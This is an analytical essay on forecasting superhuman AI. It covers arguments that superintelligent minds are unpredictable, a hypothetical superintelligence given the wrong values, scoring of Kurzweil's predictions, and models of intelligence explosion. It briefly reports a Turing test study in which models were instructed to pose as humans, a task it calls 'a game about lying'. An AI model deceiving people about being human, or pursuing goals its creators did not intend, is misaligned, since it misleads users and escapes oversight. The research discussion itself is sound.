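Suppose you give a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which is best, you can give each one 5%. A hypothetical program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. On every turn your predictions for the two programs are the same, but you have a much better chance of beating RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move that you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse than before, because it has probably found a better move than the one you had in mind. The same move from RandomBlue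 is probably a blunder, so you should expect to win sooner.

A belief about how well Deep Blue plays adds information that beliefs about its individual moves don't contain, because nobody can work through every possible game. For someone who could, the probabilities of the moves would determine the probability of the result.

In one of the posts collected by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan wrote that companies already make things too complicated for any one mind, such as the Boeing 747. No outsider could reproduce the decisions of Boeing's engineers, but an outsider could safely predict that the aircraft would fly and that Boeing would try to sell it at a profit. The example is only partly helpful, because companies consist of people, and rivals and laws restrain them.

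### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a formal argument for premise 2 in *Unpredictability of AI*. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
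2. Then she could make the same decisions herself.
3. That would make her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The result implies only that every forecaster will mispredict at least one decision. It is consistent with someone correctly predicting 999 decisions in every thousand, which would be a superb record. The title of the published version, as *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists it, includes the phrase "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", which describes the result fairly accurately. Yampolskiy himself says that predictions can still be better than random.

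He also relies on assumptions that he doesn't state. In step 3 he treats anyone who can make the same decisions as equally smart, however she arrived at them. But if the superintelligence truthfully announced its decisions a day ahead, anyone who listened could predict and copy them without becoming smarter. The proof holds only for a forecaster who has to work out the decisions herself, in time, and without help from another machine of similar ability.

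Yampolskiy relates his result to Rice's theorem, which states that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some particular way. But people can still prove things about particular programs, and the theorem applies to unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones, so it has no special connection with superior intelligence. He also cites evidence that a system's broad behaviour can be predictable even when its details are not. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied simple simulated systems whose exact behaviour nobody can find without running them step by step. They found that some of these systems follow simpler rules on a larger scale, which allow prediction.

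Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a forecaster's surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the mind being predicted. That seems doubtful even in chess. A beginner can predict the world champion's next move with certainty if the champion is in check and has only one legal move.

Equal ability isn't always enough either. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If one player decides by a fair toss of her coin, no mind can predict her choice from her reasoning, because the toss determines it. Anyone can still predict that she will win about half her games. *Impossibility Results in AI* also lists a 2001 paper by the economists Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young on the impossibility of predicting rational agents, a difficulty that doesn't depend on one agent being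 smarter than the other.

Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe. He may be right, but the proof doesn't show this, because some unpredictable actions are harmless. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the board.

### When the goal is unknown

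A forecaster may well not know what a superhuman mind wants, but Arbital argues that she could still recognise some of its methods. If explorers found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Almost any large project needs energy, so we may be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. And if an agent's past actions keep leading to the same result, it probably wants that result. These are real predictions, but they don't tell us whether the mind will leave any energy for us, which is what most people would ask first.

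Bostrom tried to get further by asking where the goals would come from. His comment on Vinge makes roughly this argument:

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence their values.
2. A superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology would let it arrange the world to suit those values.
4. So to predict the world after the singularity, we need to predict the values of the people who create the superintelligence.

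He called this view the track hypothesis. Each plausible set of values has a state of the world that satisfies it best, and once history is on the track towards one of these states, it will continue until it gets there.

This is clever because it replaces a question about superhuman minds with one about influential people shortly before such minds exist. But it works only if the creators give a superintelligence the values they intend. Bostrom granted that they could make a serious mistake and give it other values. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, except that he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build it. If such mistakes are likely, the list of possible futures is no longer short, and knowing what the creators value doesn't tell us which one to expect.

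He also accepted that a forecaster could know the right values and still know little about the future. Suppose she knew that the universe would end up containing as much pleasure as possible. She might find it hard to calculate which physical structure would achieve this, and she might have no idea what that pleasure would feel like. In this sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, though we might still predict many aspects of their behaviour.

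Chess predictions are just as abstract. "Kasparov wins" covers an enormous number of final positions, and few people mind because players care only about the result. But people care about many things in the future that a superhuman mind might not. With Vingean reasoning, we can predict only the outcomes the mind is aiming at and whatever it needs to reach them. If its goals don't involve forests or pensions, what happens to them is a side effect, and may be as hard to predict as where Kasparov's pawns end up.

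We may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that knows facts we don't and can use them in ways we would not recognise in advance as likely to succeed. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes a passage pointing out that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the options open to people in the twentieth, though both were the same species. A smarter mind has less room to surprise us in subjects we know well. For example, we have observed chemistry precisely enough to be fairly sure that no mind, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

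### Insects, goldfish and people

Even if posthumans will be to us as we are to insects, we might predict a few simple things about them, while missing nearly all the richness of their thoughts. Finney thought it unfair to insects to conclude from this comparison that prediction is hopeless. Insects probably don't understand anything, so he asked how well their instincts predict human behaviour, at the level of detail that matters to an insect. Their instincts do reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, and some people do try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around humans.

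Finney's examples come mostly from species that coped. Their instincts also evolved over a very long time, as insects with the wrong instincts died, and we would have no such period of adjustment to superhuman minds. Even well-tested instincts can fail when people do something new, such as lighting a lamp that attracts moths. His argument shows that a very limited mind can predict something about a far greater one, but it doesn't show that we would predict the things we need to.

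Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish, which suggests that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that none can understand those much higher up. In Hanson's view, the important difference is between minds that can think abstractly and minds that can't. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to understand anything in the abstract. People have general language, and they have already learned a lot from the sciences of mind about how quite different minds could work. Understanding new minds might require new concepts, but Hanson saw little reason to think we couldn't develop these ourselves or have them explained to us. He pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers in a few years of serious study. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a sharp horizon.

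Sullivan similarly thought that minds greater than ours might differ from us in degree, as a computer with plenty of memory differs from one with little. He compared a difference in kind to the difference between a computer and a wristwatch. He believed that an open-minded person could understand anything a superhuman mind could do, "given time and data".

Hanson and Sullivan make a good case that people could understand much of what superhuman minds do once they have seen it and heard the explanation. A chess amateur can follow a grandmaster's explanation of a move that she would never have found herself. But a forecaster has to make her prediction before she has the data, and understanding something afterwards doesn't mean she could have predicted it. Still, unlike goldfish, people who learn from each surprise can improve their forecasts of the next, which undermines the comparison between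 the two.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable. But over the previous five or ten years, he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one. It would base its decisions on an enormous amount of unconscious work, and would seem much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We might then find its motives fairly easy to imagine, even if its ideas kept surprising us. Vinge reserved the words "very credible" for the milder claim that a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable.

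Hanson wrote that this had "mostly satisfied" him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought the main remaining disagreement was about timing. He said most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology, but Vinge thought the same thing could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

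### Limits that apply to every mind

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He argued that people can predict an event if they have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Nobody could be certain who would win the American presidential election of 1996, for example, but forecasters could give Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole. By that standard, Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that we can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He thought forecasters could at least begin by ruling things out.

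Physics rules out some of the things a greater mind might try to do. If relativity is right, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so there is good reason to think no mind will ever do it. Other limits may be hidden in theories we already have. In 1982, researchers showed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof needed only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so the limit had gone unnoticed for more than half a century.

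Mathematics rules out some predictions. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a huge circuit from a compressed description of it. Computer scientists have proved that the work needed grows so fast that, beyond modest sizes, an ordinary computer would run out of time or space. Nielsen said this was true of quantum computers too, but nobody has proved it. AI Impacts later made a related argument from chaos, using the example of a pinball. No one can predict the ball's path after about 12 bounces, because by then an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks the ball bounces off.

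Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively measure might be attainable, but he conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of unattainable ones. Predictions of such limits are among the most reliable about superhuman minds, because they don't depend on what those minds want or how clever they are. But they are rather dull, as Nielsen more or less admitted. Knowing that nobody will travel faster than light doesn't help predict who will own what, or how people will govern themselves. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about social and political institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

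### "Unknowable" as a mental block

Several commentators also had the practical complaint that calling the singularity unpredictable discourages people from thinking about it. Bostrom wrote that making unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity tends to create "a mental block". Hanson used the same phrase and said that the word "unknowable" kept a great many intelligent people from thinking seriously past a certain point. Some of Vinge's fans rebuked others for trying, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Sandberg said that many discussions stop once someone says that nobody can predict the world after the singularity, much as religious believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. He thought this also made people feel helpless.

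That July, a member of the Extropians list wrote that he didn't see how "anyone who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about the state in question. Hanson, who had asked him and another member to explain themselves, thought both were rejecting inquiry.

Vinge did not want to stop people from speculating about superhumans. He replied that if the takeoff were soft, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". He presumably mentioned a soft takeoff because it would leave people time to act on their conclusions.

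The complaint doesn't refute the idea that the future is unknowable, because a claim can discourage people and still be true. Bostrom's version is stronger because it concerns what follows from believing the idea. He argued that if people knew nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no grounds for steering towards a good one, because they couldn't tell what their present actions would lead to. People can steer without a detailed forecast if they know that one course of action makes a good outcome somewhat more likely than another, but complete ignorance rules out even that comparison.

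Someone who thought the world after the singularity was unknowable could still have a reason to delay or prevent it. She knows what the present world is like and might not want to exchange it for one she knows nothing about.

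## How the dated forecasts have turned out

The arguments about unknowable minds apply only once such minds exist. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil also made dated forecasts about the years before then, and many of those dates had passed by October 2026.

### Good's century and Vinge's window

I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but they didn't. If he meant a probability of 55%, this one failure is weak evidence against his judgement. It isn't evidence against his argument for an intelligence explosion, which includes no dates.

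Vinge dated his forecast more carefully. Charles Platt, a fellow science-fiction writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. A forecaster who keeps repeating "thirty years from now" can never be proved wrong, so Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge was right to expect no greater-than-human intelligence before 2005, which was the easier half of his forecast. As of October 2026, machines beat the best people at a growing number of separate tasks, but none clearly exceeds the best human minds across intellectual work as a whole. His forecast window, which ends in 2030, has a little over four years left.

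The wait so far counts only modestly against Vinge's forecast. He gave no probabilities, but suppose he meant a 5% chance of an arrival before 2005, a 5% chance of one after 2030 or never, and a 90% chance spread evenly over the 26 years between. About 84% of that window has passed, which leaves about 15 percentage points for the rest of it and 5 for a later arrival or none. With these made-up numbers, his confidence in the window should have fallen from 90% to about 75%. What people have learned about AI since 1993 matters much more than the wait.

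Vinge also listed symptoms that people should notice as the singularity approached. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true. Software now does a good deal of the work of programmers, translators and illustrators, as he predicted, but mass unemployment has not followed. He also expected ideas to spread ever faster, so that even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. That seems right, but he gave no way to measure it. Finally, he thought other creative people would come to share science-fiction writers' trouble imagining the future. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers once technology made every visible marvel ordinary. Their worry is easy to understand now that image generators can produce a spectacular picture from a typed sentence.

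These symptoms are poor tests of Vinge's theory, because we would expect most of them even if no singularity were coming. Machines have been taking over increasingly skilled work for two centuries. A symptom is good evidence for a coming singularity only if it would be much less likely without one. Only mass technological unemployment comes close to meeting this standard.

Vinge wrote that if there were going to be *no* singularity, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvements required. Processor clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second, did level off at about that time, at a few gigahertz. But manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and total performance kept rising, so the sign didn't appear.

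The fact that hardware has not levelled off supports Vinge only mildly, because he tied levelling off to particular obstacles. He described a 1992 workshop at which most participants expected hardware to match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought a single neuron might compute so much that existing machines were ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge expected hardware to level off if either this minority or the philosophical arguments against machine minds were right. He later came to worry that nobody would learn to write the software, which could prevent a singularity even if hardware kept improving for decades.

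### Kurzweil marks his own work

Kurzweil made far more predictions that can be checked. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. In an earlier tally, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* examined, he counted 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

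Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years. He thought this fair because his book made predictions by decade, not by single year. This leeway was sometimes harmless. For example, he had predicted telephones that translate speech, and critics could find none on sale in June 2009, but by December several phones had popular translation apps.

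Kurzweil's verdicts on other forecasts depended on generous readings. He counted his forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore colourful iPods as pins. He had also written that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted this as true by including cameras and MP3 players as computers. A reader in 1999 might have accepted either interpretation, but probably wouldn't have expected the first.

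### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked volunteers to do the marking instead and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). A companion post describes the method. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the whole list in a random order. They scored each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them returned a total of 531 assessments. One of the nine, Olivia Schaefer, assessed all 172 statements.

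Armstrong told the volunteers to give Kurzweil's predictions until 2011 to come true, but not to give him the benefit of the doubt where his wording was ambiguous. A prediction counted only if someone in 1999 could have understood it and profited from believing it. The volunteers were not to mark a prediction down for being obvious. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, scored the same statements but could choose which ones to work on.

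In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* summarises the results.

| Predictions for | Scored by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% (including "essentially correct") | 2% (another 12% partly correct) |
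| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

After the first round, Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The poor self-assessment is hard to dispute. Judging whether he is an acceptable prognosticator requires a standard of comparison, and these statements, unlike coin tosses, have no obvious chance rate. Armstrong thought that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, because such detailed statements can be wrong in far more ways than they can be right.

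Some readers replied that a forecaster can raise his score by making easy predictions or by rewording the same prediction several times. Kurzweil had written, for example, that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would mostly stay conventional. Armstrong split this into two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for saying that local roads would change little. Another reader insisted that every part of a prediction had to be right, and put Kurzweil's score at only 10 to 20%.

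The volunteers agreed moderately well about the 2019 forecasts. The standard deviation of their ratings for each statement averaged 0.97 on a five-point scale, where 0 means complete agreement and 2 means an even split between "true" and "false". They were unanimous about only five statements, all of which they called false. These described lifelike virtual reality and phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

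Kurzweil's forecasts were less accurate at twenty years than at ten, as one would expect of someone approaching a prediction horizon. The size of the drop is uncertain because different people scored the two sets, and only the first group had instructions to allow two extra years.

Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he was mostly right but too early. Armstrong suggested scoring the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years too optimistic, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he thought. But many of the predictions describe technologies that will not disappear once people have them. His score on those can only go up, so a higher score in 2039 would not by itself show forecasting skill.

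### Chips, software and people

The totals combine very different subjects. One reader of both sets of predictions thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Kurzweil had expected carbon nanotube chips by 2019, but silicon still had no serious rival. Speech recognition and machine translation of ordinary conversation, however, had become good in the few years before the deadline, which few people in 1999 would have predicted from the software of the time.

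Kurzweil's predictions were least accurate when they depended on large numbers of people wanting something. He thought that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. The technology had been good enough for years, but people kept meeting in person. Both predictions probably came true for a time in 2020, but because the pandemic drove schools and offices online, not because of the law of accelerating returns.

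The volunteers gave their two highest scores to statements about society, which are apparent exceptions to this pattern. In both, Kurzweil predicted that an existing problem would continue, which is usually easier than predicting a new habit. One was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The other, an impressive forecast for 1999, was that privacy would still be a major political issue, with people using nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made.

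### The computing curve

Kurzweil considers his graphs his most important predictions. He wrote in 2010 that nobody can predict which company or technical standard will win, but the price and capacity of information technology are "remarkably predictable". He said computing power per dollar had followed a "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential" path for 110 years, unaffected by wars and depressions.

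Kurzweil's later figures don't fit his 2005 formula, which implies that computing power per dollar should have grown about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. In his 2024 book, he reports growth of 11,200 times, about one twentieth as much. The formula reaches that level in 2019, so computers were about four years behind it by 2023. Growth has been very fast, but the doubling time has not shrunk as the formula requires.

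Four years is a small error for a technology forecast made so far ahead, but the error becomes large if the same slower growth continues. With a doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, the level Kurzweil associates with the singularity, until about 2073. These estimates all start from Kurzweil's own data, and he chose which machines to chart.

In 1999 Kurzweil had made an even bolder prediction, that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a hostile blog post, compares this with a version of Apple's iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion operations per second, some 1,800 times too slow. The comparison is harsh, because graphics processors provide far more arithmetic for the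 money than a desktop computer does. But Kurzweil's own 2005 formula gives only about a sixth of the speed he had predicted for that price, so he had effectively lowered the forecast long before 2019.

### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, has the advantage of precise rules. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that it would not happen. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure:

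1. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member chooses three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human.
2. Each judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with each of the four candidates. This makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
3. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
4. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

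The computer has to satisfy both of the last two conditions. The computer and the people may each invent a life history. Neither the judges nor the foils may have had their intelligence enhanced by machines or genetic engineering. If a computer passes before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins.

In 2014 the promoters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil refused to count it as a pass, published a transcript of his own disappointing conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

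The claim in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) is much less dubious. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tested four systems on two separate groups of people and registered their plans in advance. Each interrogator held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then chose which they thought was human. Interrogators who can't tell the difference should choose the machine about half the time.

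The judges picked GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI, as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. They picked Meta's Llama-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which is statistically no different from chance. Both models were told to adopt a humanlike persona. Without these instructions, their performance dropped sharply, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Bergen said in Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

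The bet's rules allow the computer to pretend, so the persona wouldn't matter, but the length of the conversations would. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time, which suggests that five minutes is too short for many people to catch even a crude program. Jones and Bergen mention the Kurzweil–Kapor rules as a variant of the test and accept that longer conversations might be more demanding. Later reports of their work also mention fifteen-minute conversations, but the bet requires two hours with each candidate. A judge with that much time can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game or follow up on a small inconsistency. The committee would also choose its judges, presumably for their skill at such questioning.

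So the experiment doesn't settle the bet, though GPT-4.5 is no longer a leading model and a newer one might do better in a full session. The bet could stay open well after a machine is able to win it, because whoever asks for a session before 2029 has to pay for it, and the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

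The experiment appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2026. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported this in The Week's "Under the Radar" series, a title that seems to fit Vinge's expectation that radical ideas would become commonplace. Kurzweil has kept to his date, and La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reports that he now thinks it may prove conservative.

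Even if he wins, it will be unclear whether machines have reached human-level intelligence, though he says a valid pass would show that they have. Jones describes the test as "a game about lying for the models". A machine could fail it by answering too quickly or knowing too much, and the tested models needed careful instructions to seem less like machines. Passing a two-hour interrogation would show a great deal about a machine's conversation and reasoning, but much less about whether it could run a laboratory for a year.

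### Right dates and right theories

Kurzweil and Vinge belong to a long line of people who have put a date on human-level AI. Alan Turing expected machines to pass his test 30% of the time by 2000. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. The dates varied widely, but forecasters most often chose one 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, and found no evidence for it.

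Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that this rested on a spreadsheet error. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded the kind of argument behind each prediction, so the comparison can't show whether experts predict differently from other people. The finding that AI always seems 15 to 25 years away doesn't depend on that column, but it describes what people predict, not how accurate they are. Many of the predictions couldn't yet be checked in 2012 because their dates were still in the future.

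Kurzweil, at least, has kept the same date for human-level AI. He first named 2029 when it was thirty years away, and he named it again in 2024. He took a real risk of being wrong by holding to one date for a quarter of a century, and he deserves some credit if he turns out to be right.

Kurzweil's theory deserves less credit, because both he and Vinge based their dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Somebody with no theory of the singularity could have extended the same trend, guessed the brain's computing power and arrived at much the same years. If machines match human intelligence around 2029, that will be good evidence for their shared assumption that machine intelligence follows fairly soon after sufficiently powerful hardware, but it will hardly favour one man's account over the other's.

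Kurzweil could also be right about the year but wrong about how it would be reached. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, but the models in Jones and Bergen's experiment learned mostly from enormous quantities of text, and their designers did not copy them from brain scans. An older prediction of his has the same problem. He counts as accurate his prediction that decentralised electronic communication would bring a wave of democracy and bring down the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did collapse in 1991, but very few of its citizens had ever used a computer network.

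A late arrival would be almost as hard to interpret, because Kurzweil could blame the miss on his hardware curve, his estimate of the brain's capacity or his guess about software, without giving up the law of accelerating returns. The arrival date also wouldn't settle his disagreement with Vinge about the pace of progress afterwards.

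## Forecasting from growth curves today

Like Kurzweil, later forecasters have extended measured trends. Some have also tested whether cheaper computing is speeding up the wider economy, and others have tried to measure the feedback he assumed.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus accepts that computing has become cheaper very quickly since the 1940s, and asks when this would make the whole economy grow much faster. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

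His answer depends on substitution. Consumers need physical goods such as food, and producers need labour, energy and materials as well as information. If producers can easily replace those other inputs with information as it gets cheaper, information will take up more and more of the economy and growth will speed up. If they can't, the scarce inputs will hold growth back however good computers become. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, and the dividing line between these two cases is an elasticity of 1.

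In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the amount of labour stays fixed, information capital (such as computers and software) improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about seventy years. Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth can accelerate without computers getting better at improving computers, as long as they become a larger part of the economy, which can then make still more of them.

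Nordhaus checked American data for six signs that this was under way.

| What he measured | What an approaching singularity should bring | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between labour and capital | An elasticity above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Acceleration | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of national income | A rise | A rise of almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
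| Capital per unit of output | A faster and faster rise | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | A rise | A rise, though the share of computers themselves had recently fallen | Positive |
| Productivity in industries that use computers | Rapid growth, if official figures miss the gains in computing itself | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Only two of the six tests were positive, and both suggested that the singularity is a long way off. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of national income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach that level.

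He also looked at what people buy. If they spent a growing share of their income on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, growth in total consumption would speed up. In American data from 1929 to 2012, spending shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. Even a strong shift toward them would not have produced a singularity in his model, because unlimited growth has to come from production.

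The paper appeared in a journal as Nordhaus (2021). An online summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, gives the paper's conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

These tests would give poor warning of a singularity, because growth in the simulation looks ordinary for decades before it takes off. Slow productivity growth now therefore doesn't rule out a singularity later. The data in the 2017 draft also stop around 2015, before the current generation of AI. The two projected dates are based on the assumption that the shares will keep rising in a straight line, although capital in his model accumulates at an increasing rate. The tests are much better evidence about the past. After some seventy years of exponentially cheaper computing, the American economy wasn't growing any faster, so the computing curve had been no guide to economic growth.

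### The condition for acceleration

Nordhaus's model leaves out machines that speed up their own development. Kurzweil's equations include this feedback, but he assumed that doubling knowledge always doubled computing speed. Newer models treat the strength of the feedback as something to measure, and it may turn out to be too weak to produce runaway growth.

In most industries it has been weak. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence from fields as different as agriculture and semiconductors that new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more research. Kurzweil's smooth curve for chips therefore partly reflects the growing number of people working on them.

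AI could change this because its output can also do research. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say that for progress to accelerate once AI does all the work, each doubling of research input must more than double output, such as how efficiently AI software uses computing power.

Some arithmetic shows why the threshold is one. Let r be the number of doublings of output that one doubling of research brings. Each new doubling of output then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as much AI labour is available to do it. If speed depends only on the amount of labour, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first takes a year:

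| Doublings of output per doubling of research (r) | Length of the first three doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12, 34, 96 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 |
| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4 |

For software, Davidson and a co-author had estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end, progress nearly stops within a few years. At 1.2, growth is hyperbolic and would become infinite after about nine years, but physical limits would stop it first. Davidson and colleagues think software could become about 10¹³ times more efficient before reaching those limits, which they equate to roughly four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

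They distinguish three feedback loops, each with its own delay:

- In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other software. Training a new leading model takes about three months. They give this loop a roughly 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the design work of companies such as Nvidia. Adapting factories and producing a new stock of chips takes many months. They put the chance at 65% for this loop alone and 75% for both loops together.
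- In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories, which takes years. They put the chance at 80% alone and 90% for all three loops together.

These odds are the authors' judgements, and they leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow progress. The most surprising evidence concerns the second loop. Historically, doubling the research that went into chips brought about five doublings of computing per dollar, far above the threshold. Progress did not accelerate, because better chips did not supply more chip designers. If AI did the designing, better chips would supply more designers, though the authors expect fewer than five doublings from intellectual work alone.

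Kurzweil's curve mainly covers the second loop. He expected software to follow from brain research, on its own schedule, whereas Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first. Their account gives no single date and allows acceleration to begin, fade and start again when the next loop closes.

### What the new curves measure

Forecasters can now extend curves of AI ability as well as curves of computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Extending the older trend would have predicted only about 8 points a year. The newer trend has been a better guide so far. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 thirteen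 months later, close to the 166 or so that the newer trend would have predicted.

The other much-used curve comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and shows the task time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

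A horizon of two hours doesn't mean the system works for two hours or can do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so they worked more slowly than someone who knew the project would.

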